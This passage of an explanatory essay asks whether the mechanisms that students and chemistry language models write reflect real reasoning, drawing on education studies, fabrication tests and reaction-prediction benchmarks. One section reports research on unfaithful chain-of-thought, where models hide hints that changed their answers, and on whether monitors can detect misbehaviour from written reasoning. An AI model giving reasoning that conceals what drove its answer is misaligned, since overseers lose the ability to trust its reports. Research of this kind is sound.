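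Only two students in the whole group avoided the mistake when they saw the product, so at least 21 of the 23 who could choose the right oxygen must have chosen the wrong one. A wrong step under those conditions is almost no evidence of whether a student could have given the right one.

A defender of the third premise could reply that these students didn't understand the step in the first place. That may be true of many of them, since only about a third of those who chose the carbonyl oxygen gave the correct reason. Another third thought that the other oxygen was too crowded, and the rest chose what looked familiar. But one student, whom the researchers call Kalli, correctly explained how the charge would spread and still changed her answer. When asked what she was now focusing on, she replied, "How to get from that reactant to that product shown." She is a counterexample to the third premise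 even if understanding requires giving the right reason.

Another task used a Grignard reagent, which supplies a carbon group together with its electron pair. When the students saw only the reactants, they correctly had the reagent attack a carbonyl carbon. When they could see the product, they all switched to an implausible mechanism in which the reagent directly displaced a methoxide group. One explained, "I was trying to make the reactants look like products."

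Knowing the product can also change students' reasoning without changing their answer. In the simplest task, water attacked a carbocation, as in the second step of the tert-butanol mechanism. At first, 21 students explained that the electron-rich oxygen would attack the electron-poor carbon. When they knew the product, 11 of the students' comments shifted towards how to form it. At least one of them drew exactly the same step as before, so a grader looking only at the route would not have noticed the change in reasoning.

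The experiment had a small sample and used only one type of task. The version with the product also always came second, and being asked the same question again may have suggested to some students that their first answer was wrong. Still, this alone is unlikely to explain why nearly everyone changed their answer on the methyl formate task, especially since the students gave the product as their reason.

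DeCocq and Bhattacharyya conclude that the usual exam question, which gives the reactants and product and asks for the mechanism, may hide students' ability to reason. oMeBench uses this format. The same effect might also help explain why two Qwen models did worse on FukuyamaBench when given the product. But it can't be general among models, because Gemini-3.0-Pro and GPT-5 did much better on the basic problems when given the product.

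### What does skipping the mechanism cost?

The evidence so far favours leniency towards a wrong route. The main evidence against leniency comes from Houchlei and colleagues, who gave the 2012 tasks to students in two organic chemistry courses at one university. One was a traditional lecture course. In the other, Organic Chemistry, Life, the Universe and Everything (OCLUE), students regularly had to draw a reaction's mechanism and explain in writing how and why the reaction happens.

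The comparison covers about 165 OCLUE students and 185 traditional students, with slightly different numbers for each task. The two groups had similar admission test scores and earlier grades. These are the results near the end of the second semester:

| Reaction | Plausible product, OCLUE | Plausible product, traditional | Product and all steps sound, OCLUE | Product and all steps sound, traditional |
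|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water adds to an alkene | 76% | 75% | 64% | 21% |
| Water adds to an alkyne | 62% | 48% | 38% | 10% |
| An alkyne loses a proton, then attacks | 31% | 9% | 18% | 1% |
| A nucleophile attacks a carbonyl | 68% | 55% | 53% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar reaction | 45% | 8% | 27% | 2% |

On the first reaction, the two courses look identical if a grader marks only the product. But the product score overstates sound reasoning by 54 percentage points in the traditional course and by 12 points in OCLUE. More than 70% of the traditional students' correct products came with steps that were missing or at least partly wrong. Students can therefore produce the same mismatch that critics find in language models, and on a large scale. However, many of the traditional students drew no mechanism, which is a different fault from drawing an impossible one.

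Houchlei and colleagues describe the differences in familiar products as small. That is fair for the first reaction but understates the difference in the third, where 31% of one group and 9% of the other succeeded.

The unfamiliar reaction involved a molecule with both an alcohol group and an acid chloride, which is a carbonyl group with a chlorine attached. A student who follows the electrons can work out that the alcohol's oxygen attacks the carbonyl carbon in the same molecule, closing a ring and driving out chloride. OCLUE students were more than five times as likely as traditional students to find a plausible product. The abstract says they were "over three times" as likely to both draw reasonable steps and reach a plausible product, but the detailed results give 27% against 2%, a ratio of more than thirteen. That ratio is unstable because 2% of the traditional group is only a handful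 of people.

In an earlier test, two weeks into the second semester, the traditional students did better on the product of the first reaction (69% to 58%) but much worse on the full mechanism (11% to 40%). Anyone who judged the courses by products at that point would have picked the wrong one as the better preparation for unfamiliar chemistry.

The study doesn't prove that sound mechanisms caused the better predictions. OCLUE awards marks for effort on homework, so its students may have been more willing to try something new. Among students who missed the unfamiliar product, 71% in the traditional course attempted no plausible mechanism, against 23% in OCLUE. The researchers also belong to the group that designed OCLUE. They tried to limit bias by hiding from the coders which course each answer came from, and the traditional students had a larger incentive to take part (1% of their grade,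 against 0.1% for OCLUE students). But the study tested only one unfamiliar reaction, and another might have given a smaller gap.

### Two readings of the human evidence

Educators usually treat routes built backwards from the product as a sign that students don't understand mechanisms. In the OCLUE results, one course's students drew sound steps more often and also did much better on new chemistry, which gives educators a practical reason for this view. The Royal Society of Chemistry accordingly advises teachers to give marks for intermediate steps and for a sensible analysis of the reactants, even when the final answer is wrong.

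*Rethinking the Mechanistic Approach to Teaching Organic Chemistry* offers a kinder interpretation. Most research over two decades indicates that students need to know a reaction before they can infer its mechanism. On this view, learners make sense of a mechanism by working from the drawings of reactants and products, and courses should teach the reactions first. Professional chemists also start from a known product when they propose a mechanism for a new reaction. Unlike the students, they then ask whether each step is plausible and look for evidence against it.

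Both readings undermine the strict form of the third premise, because people with some real understanding do write faulty routes. The weaker claim that people who understand a reaction write faulty routes less often than people who don't still stands. How strongly one faulty route suggests a lack of understanding depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates. Suppose that, when they can see the product, people who understand a reaction write a faulty route 30% of the time and people who don't understand it do so 60% of the time. A single faulty route then only doubles the odds that its writer lacks understanding. If the rates were 2% and 60%, it would multiply those odds by 30.

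Nobody has measured these rates for language models, and human rates may not carry over. A student who gets the wrong oxygen is following a recognisable line of thought, but nothing in these studies resembles the fifteenth carbon that appeared without a source in the pyrrole route. The OCLUE comparison suggests that stronger evidence could come from testing models on reactions unlike those they have seen. If bad routes reflect pattern matching in models too, the models that write them should do especially badly on these reactions.

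## Does the written route show how the model reached its answer?

A faulty route is evidence of pattern matching only if the route shows how the model got its product. For the students who added their arrows after drawing the product, the arrows did not show how they had reached it.

A language model writes its response in small pieces called tokens. It chooses each token by running a calculation over the question and everything it has written so far, and none of that calculation appears in the text. Because this calculation includes the earlier steps of the written route, those steps can affect the product the model gives, but the model may also get the product directly from the question. Written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

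### Three ways a route can relate to its product

In the tert-butanol route with reversed polarity, a carbanion appears in place of a carbocation. If the written steps produce the answer, with the model working out each line from the one before, then the carbanion is a real error in its working. It should lead to the wrong product, since a tert-butyl carbanion in water becomes isobutane. If the model still ends at tert-butanol, either a second error cancelled the first or the product didn't come from that line. The correct product is therefore a reason to doubt that the model used the faulty step to reach its answer.

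The model may instead have reached tert-butanol another way and written the steps to justify it. It might have recalled the reaction, copied the product from the prompt, or worked it out correctly in its hidden calculation. The carbanion would show that the written mechanism is wrong, but not how the model reached the product.

The steps may instead be working notes, as when someone jots down part of a structure to keep track of it and adds a careless remark. The model would use some of what it wrote and ignore the rest, so a false statement in the notes might not affect the answer. A single response can also combine all three.

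To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can change something the model wrote, let it continue from there and see whether the answer changes.

### Functional groups that aren't there

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on four open models in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*. They first checked how often the written reasoning was false. The models have between 8 and 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three of them, Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether-0, specialise in chemistry, and the fourth is a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included writing a molecule's SMILES from a written description, describing a molecule, retrosynthesis, and designing or editing molecules.

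Chemical reasoning is easier to check than most, because a claim such as "this molecule contains a carboxylic acid" is either true of the structure or not. The check works as follows:

1. A program searches the written reasoning for the names of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecules, using a fixed list with synonyms.
2. For descriptions that the model turns into molecules, the program ignores groups that the model mentions only as part of a precursor.
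3. RDKit searches the relevant structures for each remaining group.
4. If the group is in none of them, the claim counts as a fabrication.

When a model writes a molecule from a description, the program accepts a group if it appears in the description, the model's answer or the reference molecule. The program therefore doesn't count it as fabrication when a model draws the wrong molecule but describes that drawing accurately. In one printed example, Chem-R wrote about nitrogen atoms while working out a molecule that has none, then gave exactly the right SMILES.

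One of the researchers reviewed 257 of the extracted claims without knowing which model had made them and confirmed 249 (96.9%). Nobody counted the claims the program missed, which could include false statements in unusual wording.

Even the most accurate of the four models fabricated about 14% of its claims. The most useful figures come from Chem-R's answers to 3,300 descriptions, because Li and colleagues report how often right answers and fabrications occurred together. The second row of this table follows by subtraction from their totals:

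| Chem-R's answer | No fabrication found | At least one fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% | 59% |

About 31% of the right answers came with a fabrication. This is a direct count, whereas the published totals for ChemCoTBench-V2 gave only upper and lower limits. Li and colleagues' score for the extent of fabrication has almost no correlation with whether the answer is right (below 0.02 in absolute value). A chemist who found no false claim in Chem-R's reasoning could expect the answer to be right 43% of the time, and finding one would lower that only to 37%.

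### Changing what the model wrote

A false claim can sit beside a right answer if the model doesn't use the claim. To test this, Li and colleagues took responses that had been right, replaced the functional groups in the reasoning with wrong ones and had the model write its answer again. For comparison, they replaced the names with harmless synonyms, or replaced the entire reasoning with what the model had written about another molecule. These are the results for about 4,950 of Chem-R's right answers:

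| Change to the written reasoning | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Synonyms for the functional groups | 2.3% |
| Wrong functional groups | 7% |
| Reasoning about another molecule | about 30% |

The wrong names spoiled only slightly more answers than the synonyms, but corrupting the question had a much larger effect. In the 669 responses where Li and colleagues tried both, a wrong group spoiled 5.1% of the answers when it was in the reasoning and 41.3% when it was in the question. Across three models, including a retrained version of Chem-R, the rates ranged from 1% to 11% for the reasoning and from 16% to 78% for the question.

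Li and colleagues found the same result when they calculated how likely the model was to write the original correct answer after each change. A wrong group in Chem-R's reasoning lowered the probability of each token by an average of about 0.07%, compared with about 18% for a wrong group in the question.

The contrast with the question is partly expected, because the high figures partly measure how closely the model follows the question. If a description names an ester instead of an acid, a model that follows it should draw the ester, which the program will mark wrong. Synonyms are the fairer comparison, and they lead to the same conclusion, that the names of functional groups in the reasoning have little influence on the answer.

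The model might have ignored a wrong name only because the question still contained the right one. Li and colleagues therefore separated claims that repeated the question from claims that the model had derived. Corrupting either kind had almost no effect on the probability of the right answer.

The reasoning as a whole does affect the answers, however, because replacing it with another molecule's reasoning made about 30% of them wrong. Some of these errors may come from misleading content in the replacement rather than from the loss of useful content. About 70% of the answers stayed correct even so, which suggests that Chem-R usually gets the information it needs from the question.

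### Drafts in SMILES

Some of the influence comes from structures that the model drafts along the way. Chem-R often writes fragments of SMILES before it gives an answer. Li and colleagues selected correct answers whose reasoning contained such a draft and replaced the draft with a valid but wrong structure. This made 11.4% of the answers wrong, compared with 5.7% when they changed the functional groups in the same responses. In the retrained version of Chem-R, the figures were 31.9% and 1.8%.

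In 77% of the responses with drafts, the model drafted only part of the structure, and among these a wrong draft still made 11.5% of the answers wrong. The effect is therefore probably not just the model copying a full answer it had written early.

This pattern fits working notes better than a derivation or a justification written after the answer was settled. False functional groups should do more harm if every statement in the reasoning counted, and changing a draft shouldn't matter if the answer were already settled. Chem-R's answers seem to depend on the structures it writes down and very little on its remarks about them.

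The effect is still modest, since nearly nine in ten of Chem-R's answers survived a wrong draft. Replacing the draft with a placeholder did less damage than using a wrong structure. The draft evidently influences the model's answer, but the model doesn't always need one.

Other models may write different kinds of intermediate text. ChemDFM-R wrote SMILES drafts in only 8% of its correct responses, so Li and colleagues use it as a negative control, a case where they expect little effect. Yet when it did write a draft, corrupting that draft spoiled 7.3% of the answers, not far below Chem-R's 11.4%. The models differ mainly in how often they write drafts. To see what else ChemDFM-R relied on, Li and colleagues measured how sensitive its answers were to each token in the reasoning. The results pointed to names, numbered positions and ring frameworks, but the researchers did not test those directly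 by changing them.

### From functional groups to mechanisms

These results come from fairly small models, and the claims concern functional groups rather than mechanism steps. Li and colleagues say their check is less informative about broad mechanistic reasoning. For retrosynthesis, the program looks for each group only in the product and the predicted reactants, so a correct remark about a group that exists only in an intermediate could count as a fabrication.

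A mechanism resembles the drafts more than the remarks in one respect, because its intermediates are SMILES strings. A wrong intermediate might influence the product more than a wrong functional-group name does. Researchers could test this by taking a sound route to tert-butanol, changing `C[C+](C)C` to `C[C-](C)C`, and letting the model continue. The prompt would have to leave out the product. If the model wrote isobutane, it would be using the intermediate, but if it still wrote tert-butanol, the step probably contributed little.

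On oMeBench, the written route is the answer itself, not the reasoning behind it. Xu and Zhang ask for the steps as a list in JSON, a standard data format, and score only that list, though the model may reason at length before writing it. The vinylcyclopropane route therefore shows how a model wrote a mechanism on request, but not how it would have predicted the product. Even on the FukuyamaBench task that withholds the product, a model could choose one before writing the first step.

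Writing a mechanism and finding an answer may also draw on different skills. *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025) tested models on retrosynthesis, asking for both the reactants and a template, the general pattern of bond changes in the reaction. Reasoning in writing first improved accuracy on the reactants, but models that reasoned this way did worse on templates than models that didn't.

### How faithful is written reasoning in general?

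Outside chemistry, a common test is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a model chooses answer A to a multiple-choice question but switches to C when the prompt also says that the user believes C is right. The hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave this test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young cites lower rates from Chen and colleagues (2025), of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Such figures depend partly on how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

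Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who grades only a finished list of mechanism steps may miss a similar amount of what appears in the reasoning.

Hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions as well. Even so, *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of whether observers can detect misbehaviour from what models write, found that the reasoning of leading models is generally, though not perfectly, informative, and that longer reasoning is typically more informative.

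Stronger models may depend less on what they write. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing any steps. A leading model's written routes could therefore be weaker evidence of how it found a product than Chem-R's drafts are.

### Predicting products without writing any steps

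In *LatentChem*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a chemistry model that can work through hidden steps, made of numbers instead of words, before answering. They first trained it on written chemical reasoning. Then they rewarded it only for correct, valid and properly formatted answers, with no bonus for brevity, and on most tasks it stopped writing out its reasoning. It still won about 60% of non-tied comparisons on ChemCoTBench against a version that reasoned in words.

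Ye and colleagues conclude that the reasoning had moved into the hidden steps. Their evidence is that performance tended to fall when they replaced the early hidden steps with random noise.

Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, dispute this. They replaced the model's hidden steps with those it had computed for a different molecule. On six tasks that involve improving a molecule's properties, its scores were between 94.5% and 103.3% of the originals. One fixed set of hidden steps, used for every molecule in a task, worked about as well. The hidden steps seem to act more like a general instruction to answer directly than like a derivation. The noise test doesn't contradict this, because disturbing an early step also disrupts all the later ones, while Lu and colleagues replaced the finished series.

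They also trained their own models and tested them on 200 reactions. The two that used hidden steps named the recorded product 77% of the time. When given hidden steps from another reaction, they scored 77% and 78%, and removing the hidden steps changed the scores by at most 1.5 percentage points. So these models can predict about three quarters of the products without writing a mechanism or using hidden steps specific to the reaction.

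A model that writes both a route and a product could be predicting the product directly from the reactants, without using the written route. That prediction wouldn't necessarily be shallow, because the model's calculation might still track electrons even if the written route shows them moving incorrectly.

### Looking for chemistry inside the model

Researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model to find out whether it reached its answer by the route it wrote. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from those numbers.

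Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, used probes on a small model that generates drug-like molecules as SMILES. The best probe was 99% accurate at reading how many more bonds each atom could form. Varadi and colleagues then shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that the probe linked to more spare bonds. This raised the probability of a double or triple bond but rarely changed what the model wrote.

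A model that tracks valence in this way can avoid a five-bonded carbon. It could still reverse the polarity of a step, because that breaks no valence rule.

The shift matters as evidence because a fact can be read from a model's internal states without affecting its answers. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a probe could read information about a molecule's rings from the hidden steps, yet swapping those steps for another molecule's barely changed the scores. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between how well probes read molecular properties and how well models do on benchmarks.

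Other studies find that models' internal patterns reflect both chemistry and the way a molecule is spelled. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) examined MolFormer, a model trained on canonical SMILES. The early stages of its computation mostly track positions in the string, while later ones respond to atoms in particular surroundings, such as a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. But writing the same molecule in another order, such as `OCC` instead of `CCO` for ethanol, disturbed these patterns more than an invalid string did. If the patterns represented only the molecule, both spellings would produce the same ones. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) found features inside another model that correlate with structural motifs, physical properties and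 classes of drugs.

All of these studies concern single molecules. *ChemBART* (2026), which introduces a model trained on reactions, comes closer to mechanisms. In one example, a Grignard reagent replaces the bromine in an alkyl bromide. The researchers examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and found a strong link between the two atoms that form the new bond, the reagent's negatively charged carbon and the carbon that carries the bromine.

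We would expect that link from a model that follows electrons from source to sink, but also from one that has seen these two kinds of atom join in many reactions. *ChemBART* describes such links as statistical co-occurrence patterns. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an experiment like Varadi and colleagues', but on an intermediate. Researchers would have to find a model's internal representation of the carbocation as it predicts tert-butanol, alter that representation and see whether the product changes as the chemistry requires.

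## Do models that predict familiar products fail on unfamiliar chemistry?

As reactions move further from the training data, a model that finds products by their resemblance to known examples should lose much more accuracy than one that tracks what makes a reaction happen. Researchers can measure this loss from the products alone, even if the mechanism the model wrote had nothing to do with its answer. Similarly, in the comparison of the two chemistry courses, the two groups of students did equally well on one familiar product but very differently on an unfamiliar one.

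Unfamiliar reactions are often also harder, so a model's errors on them may reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Tran and colleagues found that specialised retrosynthesis models lose accuracy on more complex products and reactions even when the training and test reactions come from the same database. Low scores on FukuyamaBench's research-level problems, which Dang and colleagues describe as largely unsolved, are therefore not enough on their own to show pattern matching.

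The clearest results come from specialised networks that only translate the SMILES of reactants into the SMILES of products. These networks are not general language models and can't explain their answers, but researchers know exactly which reactions were in the training data.

### Right products for the wrong reasons

The Molecular Transformer, a neural network, predicts the recorded product for about 90% of test reactions from US patents. *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021) traces its predictions to parts of the input and to training reactions.

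For the input, they chose reactions with two plausible products and calculated the difference between the probabilities that the model gave them. They then moved in small steps from a blank input, made only of the dots that separate molecules in SMILES, to the real one. This gives each part of the input a share of the difference:

share of part *i* = (real value of *i* − blank value of *i*) × average effect of a small change in *i* along the way

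A part matters to the model if its share is well above what an equal split would give it. To find the relevant training reactions, Kovács and colleagues looked for those with the closest values in the 256 numbers the network uses internally to represent each reaction.

The model did well on epoxidation, which adds an oxygen atom across a carbon–carbon double bond. When a molecule has two such bonds, the one with more carbon groups attached usually reacts first because it is richer in electrons. The model predicted this correctly, and large shares of the prediction were attributed to the two methyl groups responsible. It failed completely on a Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules into a six-membered ring. The patent data contained only seven reactions that fit this pattern, too few for the model to learn it.

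The third case was a right answer for a wrong reason. A Friedel–Crafts acylation attaches a carbonyl group to a benzene ring, as in this simple example with fluorobenzene:

`Fc1ccccc1.CC(=O)Cl>>CC(=O)c1ccc(F)cc1.Cl`

The new group goes mainly to the para position, directly opposite the fluorine, because a lone pair on fluorine makes that position richer in electrons. The model correctly predicted the para product of a similar reaction, but the fluorine contributed almost nothing to the prediction. Kovács and colleagues then replaced the fluorine with electron-withdrawing groups, which direct the new group to a meta position, next to the para one, but the model still predicted the para product.

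A model that always predicted para would be right for 98% of these reactions in the training data. To see whether this imbalance caused the error, Kovács and colleagues trained new models on artificial reactions and tested them on equal numbers of para and meta products. A model trained on a balanced set learned to predict both equally often. Another, trained on 100 para reactions for every meta one, never learned to predict meta, even though the test used the same meta-directing starting materials as its training set.

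Part of the imbalance arises because electron-withdrawing groups also make the ring much less reactive, so chemists rarely attempt Friedel–Crafts acylations on such rings. Nitrobenzene, which appears in the artificial data, is so unreactive that chemists use it as a solvent for this reaction. The model's para predictions are still wrong, but the best answer for some of the altered molecules may therefore be "no reaction", which the model could not learn because the patent data contain only successes.

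### Removing near-duplicates

Chemists who patent a drug usually describe many closely related molecules, so a random split of patent reactions puts some of these molecules in the training set and others in the test set. When Kovács and colleagues randomly split reactions into halves, 78% of test reactions had a product whose similarity to a training product was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then made stricter splits and retrained the Molecular Transformer and WLDN5, a network that works on graphs of atoms and bonds instead of text.

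| Highest similarity allowed between test and training products | Molecular Transformer | WLDN5 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (random split) | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| 0.6 | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.6% | 69.3% |

Close relatives in the training data may account for up to 16 points of the original score. The effect could be smaller, because the stricter splits also put more rare reaction patterns into the test set. Without close relatives, the Molecular Transformer still predicted about three quarters of the products correctly.

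Every reaction pattern in the test sets also appears in the training data, so this experiment tests memory of particular molecules rather than performance on new kinds of chemistry.

### New patents, new years and new reactions

*Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network very similar to the Molecular Transformer, trained on a million patent reactions. The network scored 65% when reactions were split randomly between the training and test sets. Its score fell to 58% when all the reactions from a patent had to be in the same set, and to 55% when all the reactions from a patent author had to be.

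Chemists have habits that can reveal who made a molecule. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a program to guess which of 1,815 authors had published a molecule, and the right author was among its first five guesses 60% of the time. A second program then predicted whether the molecule would act on a given protein, using only the guessed authors and the protein's identity. It scored 0.652, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a similar program that received the molecule's structure scored 0.656, so neither did very well. The close scores are weaker evidence that the structure-based program relies on authorship than they may seem, because the author guesses come from the structure and preserve much of it.

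Bradshaw and colleagues also trained models on reactions up to a given year and tested them on later ones. Accuracy fell as the gap grew. One cause is that chemists adopt new reactions, such as the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, first published in 1994, which uses palladium to join a nitrogen atom to an aromatic ring. The table shows how models with different training cutoffs did on the same set of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions.

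| Last year in training data | Buchwald–Hartwig examples in training data | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | 5% |
| 2000 | 26 | 15% |
| 2004 | 126 | 24% |
| 2010 | 520 | 39% |
| 2014 | 1,071 | 49% |
| 2018 | 1,684 | 64% |

The network needed about a thousand examples to get half of the products right, whereas a chemist could learn the basic pattern from a single paper.

In the strictest test, Bradshaw and colleagues removed a whole type of reaction from the training data. They also trained a second model with 1,000 examples of that type added back, to separate the effect of the reactions being unfamiliar from the effect of their being difficult.

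| Reaction type | No examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling with a triflate | 83% | 85% |
| Suzuki coupling with a chloride | 74% | 81% |
| All Suzuki couplings | 51% | 76% |
| Grignard reagent with an ester | 10% | 85% |
| Heck reaction | 7% | 63% |

The triflate and chloride reactions differ from other Suzuki couplings only in the leaving group, so the model could predict their products by analogy. When trained without any Suzuki couplings, it still predicted half the products correctly, probably because other metal-catalysed couplings in the training data look similar. A model can therefore get some unfamiliar reactions right when they resemble ones it was trained on.

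The Grignard result is more interesting, because the model had part of the knowledge it needed. A Grignard reagent usually adds once to a carbonyl group, and the reaction stops there. With an ester, the first addition drives out a leaving group and produces another reactive carbonyl group, so a second addition usually follows. For example, methyl acetate becomes acetone and then tert-butanol:

1. `CC(=O)OC` → `CC(=O)C`
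2. `CC(=O)C` → `CC(C)(C)O`

The model predicted only 4.5% of these double additions correctly. When Bradshaw and colleagues put its first product back in as a reactant, the score rose to 49.7%. They conclude that the model had learned the chemistry but not what counts as a single reaction. That seems a little generous, since the researchers decided that the reaction should continue, and a chemist makes that decision by noticing that the new carbonyl group can still react.

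Many of the errors on the Heck reaction, which joins a carbon fragment to an alkene, were also close to the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 7% to 17% when the researchers ignored the three-dimensional arrangement of the product, and to 42% when they also accepted a bond at the wrong position.

Some specialised models have made useful predictions outside familiar chemistry. The graph-based method in *Modelling Chemical Reasoning to Predict Reactions* (2016) predicted the correct products for 35% of 13,000 reactions that no rule extracted from the literature up to 2013 could explain. More recently, *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* describes a laboratory test on 11 pairs of reactants that had previously failed to react usefully. A model ranked 1,092 sets of conditions for each pair, and chemists tried the top four, obtaining a yield above 10% for 10 of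 the 11 pairs. However, six of the pairs had previously failed under only one set of conditions, so some may not have been difficult.

### The same chemistry in a different notation

Companies rarely disclose what their general language models trained on, so outsiders can't split the data in these ways. But they can test a model on the same reaction written in different notations. Tert-butyl bromide, for example, is `CC(C)(C)Br` in SMILES and 2-bromo-2-methylpropane in IUPAC's systematic naming scheme. A model should predict the same product for its reaction with water in either notation.

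In *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini 300 reactions, each written in both SMILES and IUPAC notation. After a correction for chance, a model's two predictions for the same reaction agreed at most 1% of the time. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't grasp the underlying chemistry.

The test can't distinguish gaps in a model's chemistry knowledge from trouble with the notation. A model that parses a long name incorrectly may predict the wrong product even if it has learned the reaction. Consistent predictions aren't proof of understanding either. When Yan and colleagues trained small models with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, the predictions became more consistent but no more accurate.

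The prompts also told the models to give the product directly, which may have lowered their accuracy. On translation between SMILES and IUPAC names, Yan and colleagues report 0.3% accuracy for o3-mini. But *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the same model correctly named about 80% of one set of molecules on medium or high reasoning settings and about 33% on the low setting. That test used different molecules and accepted any name that software could convert back into the right molecule, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues.

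Notation still affects newer models. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai compared 16 models across nine notations and found that no notation was best for every task. Formats that list atoms and bonds explicitly did best on questions about structure, while IUPAC names did best on matching molecules to descriptions. In tests by Hu and colleagues, models converted common names to IUPAC names with 44.5% to 78.8% accuracy, well above their scores for converting common names to SMILES.

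A stricter variation keeps SMILES but writes the molecule differently. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, tested 38 open-weight models with questions about molecular structure that a program can answer exactly. These four strings all represent nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3:

| String | Change |
|---|---|
| `NC(=O)c1cccnc1` | none (canonical) |
| `c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O` | starts from a different atom |
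| `NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1` | shows the ring's double bonds explicitly |
| `NC(=O)c8cccnc8` | closes the ring with 8 instead of 1 |

The ten best models all lost accuracy under each kind of change. Changing the ring number is the most revealing test because it makes the molecule no harder to read, so a model that loses accuracy there must depend partly on familiar strings.

A model could guess how many rings or alcohol groups a molecule has from what is typical, without finding them. In the same benchmark, Bartmann and colleagues therefore also asked which atoms belonged to each feature. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on locating, so most of its correct counts probably came from finding the right atoms. However, these questions don't test whether a model can predict a reaction, and Bartmann and colleagues left out the strongest closed models.

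### Changing the molecule or the conditions

In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from relying on familiar molecules without making the notation harder. Each question gives a known molecule and describes a change to it in words, such as replacing a fluorine atom with a hydroxyl group. The model must make a prediction about the changed molecule without seeing its name or SMILES. When asked separately to write the changed molecule, four leading models succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, so trouble with notation can explain only a small part of their errors.

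Resemblance between molecules strongly influenced some predictions. In two tasks, the models had to predict whether a modified molecule was biologically active. When Claude Opus 4.8 was also given the original molecule's activity, it always copied that answer, so it was right whenever the two molecules' activities matched and wrong whenever they differed. Copying would work better in practice because similar molecules usually behave alike, whereas Su and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of matching and differing pairs.

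In their reaction task, models had to predict the yield of a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction after one component, such as the base, was changed. Even with a complete description of the new reaction, their predictions were off by an average of 32 to 56 percentage points, whereas always guessing the average yield would have been off by an average of 22 points. This suggests that the models lack knowledge, although yields are hard to predict even for chemists. When the researchers supplied a false yield for the original reaction, 61% to 98% of the predictions moved in the same direction. A chemist would also use the yield of a nearly identical reaction as a guide, so this alone is not a fault.

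Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 5,000 patent reactions in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. Without special training, Claude Opus 5 predicted 78.7% of the recorded products, GPT-6 Astra 63.0% and the open-weight Kimi K3 57.4%. The patents are public, so the models may have been trained on some of these reactions.

The data often omit the substance that drives the reaction, such as the reducing agent that turns a ketone into an alcohol, and the prompt may even read "No reagents". Kimi K3 typically concluded that no reaction would occur. Aneesh and colleagues count this as a genuine error, but it is chemically the better answer, because acetone with nothing added remains acetone. A much smaller model trained on the same dataset did far better than Kimi K3 on these reactions, presumably because it had learned which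 reactions the incomplete records usually stand for. The product score rewarded pattern matching here, as it did when specialised models invented the missing palladium in a Suzuki coupling.

Tests on recent reactions are scarce. *RxnOptBench* (2026) has 4,773 questions about reaction conditions, drawn from papers first published in 2025. These reactions may not be new to every model, because training cutoffs differ and some are secret. No published test appears to give current language models reactions from after their cutoff and also alter the conditions so that the product should change.

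### What a decisive experiment would vary

Such an experiment would start with a model whose training data researchers can search. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) shows how to do this for single molecules, accepting a test molecule only if none of four written forms appears in any of seven open collections of training text. For reactions, researchers would also have to search for the same type of reaction on similar molecules. For closed models, they would need unpublished reactions, preferably ones chemists have just carried out.

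The experiment would then vary three things independently:

1. **The reactants.** Some would be well known, such as tert-butyl bromide, and others would be absent from the training data but equally easy for a chemist.
2. **The conditions.** For tert-butyl bromide, replacing water with methanol or adding sodium ethoxide should change the product, but replacing sodium ethoxide with potassium ethoxide should not.
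3. **The notation.** Each reaction would appear in canonical SMILES, rewritten SMILES and IUPAC names.

Different weaknesses should produce different patterns of errors:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Right for known reactants, wrong for equally easy new ones | memorised reactions |
| Right in one notation, wrong in another | trouble reading or writing the notation |
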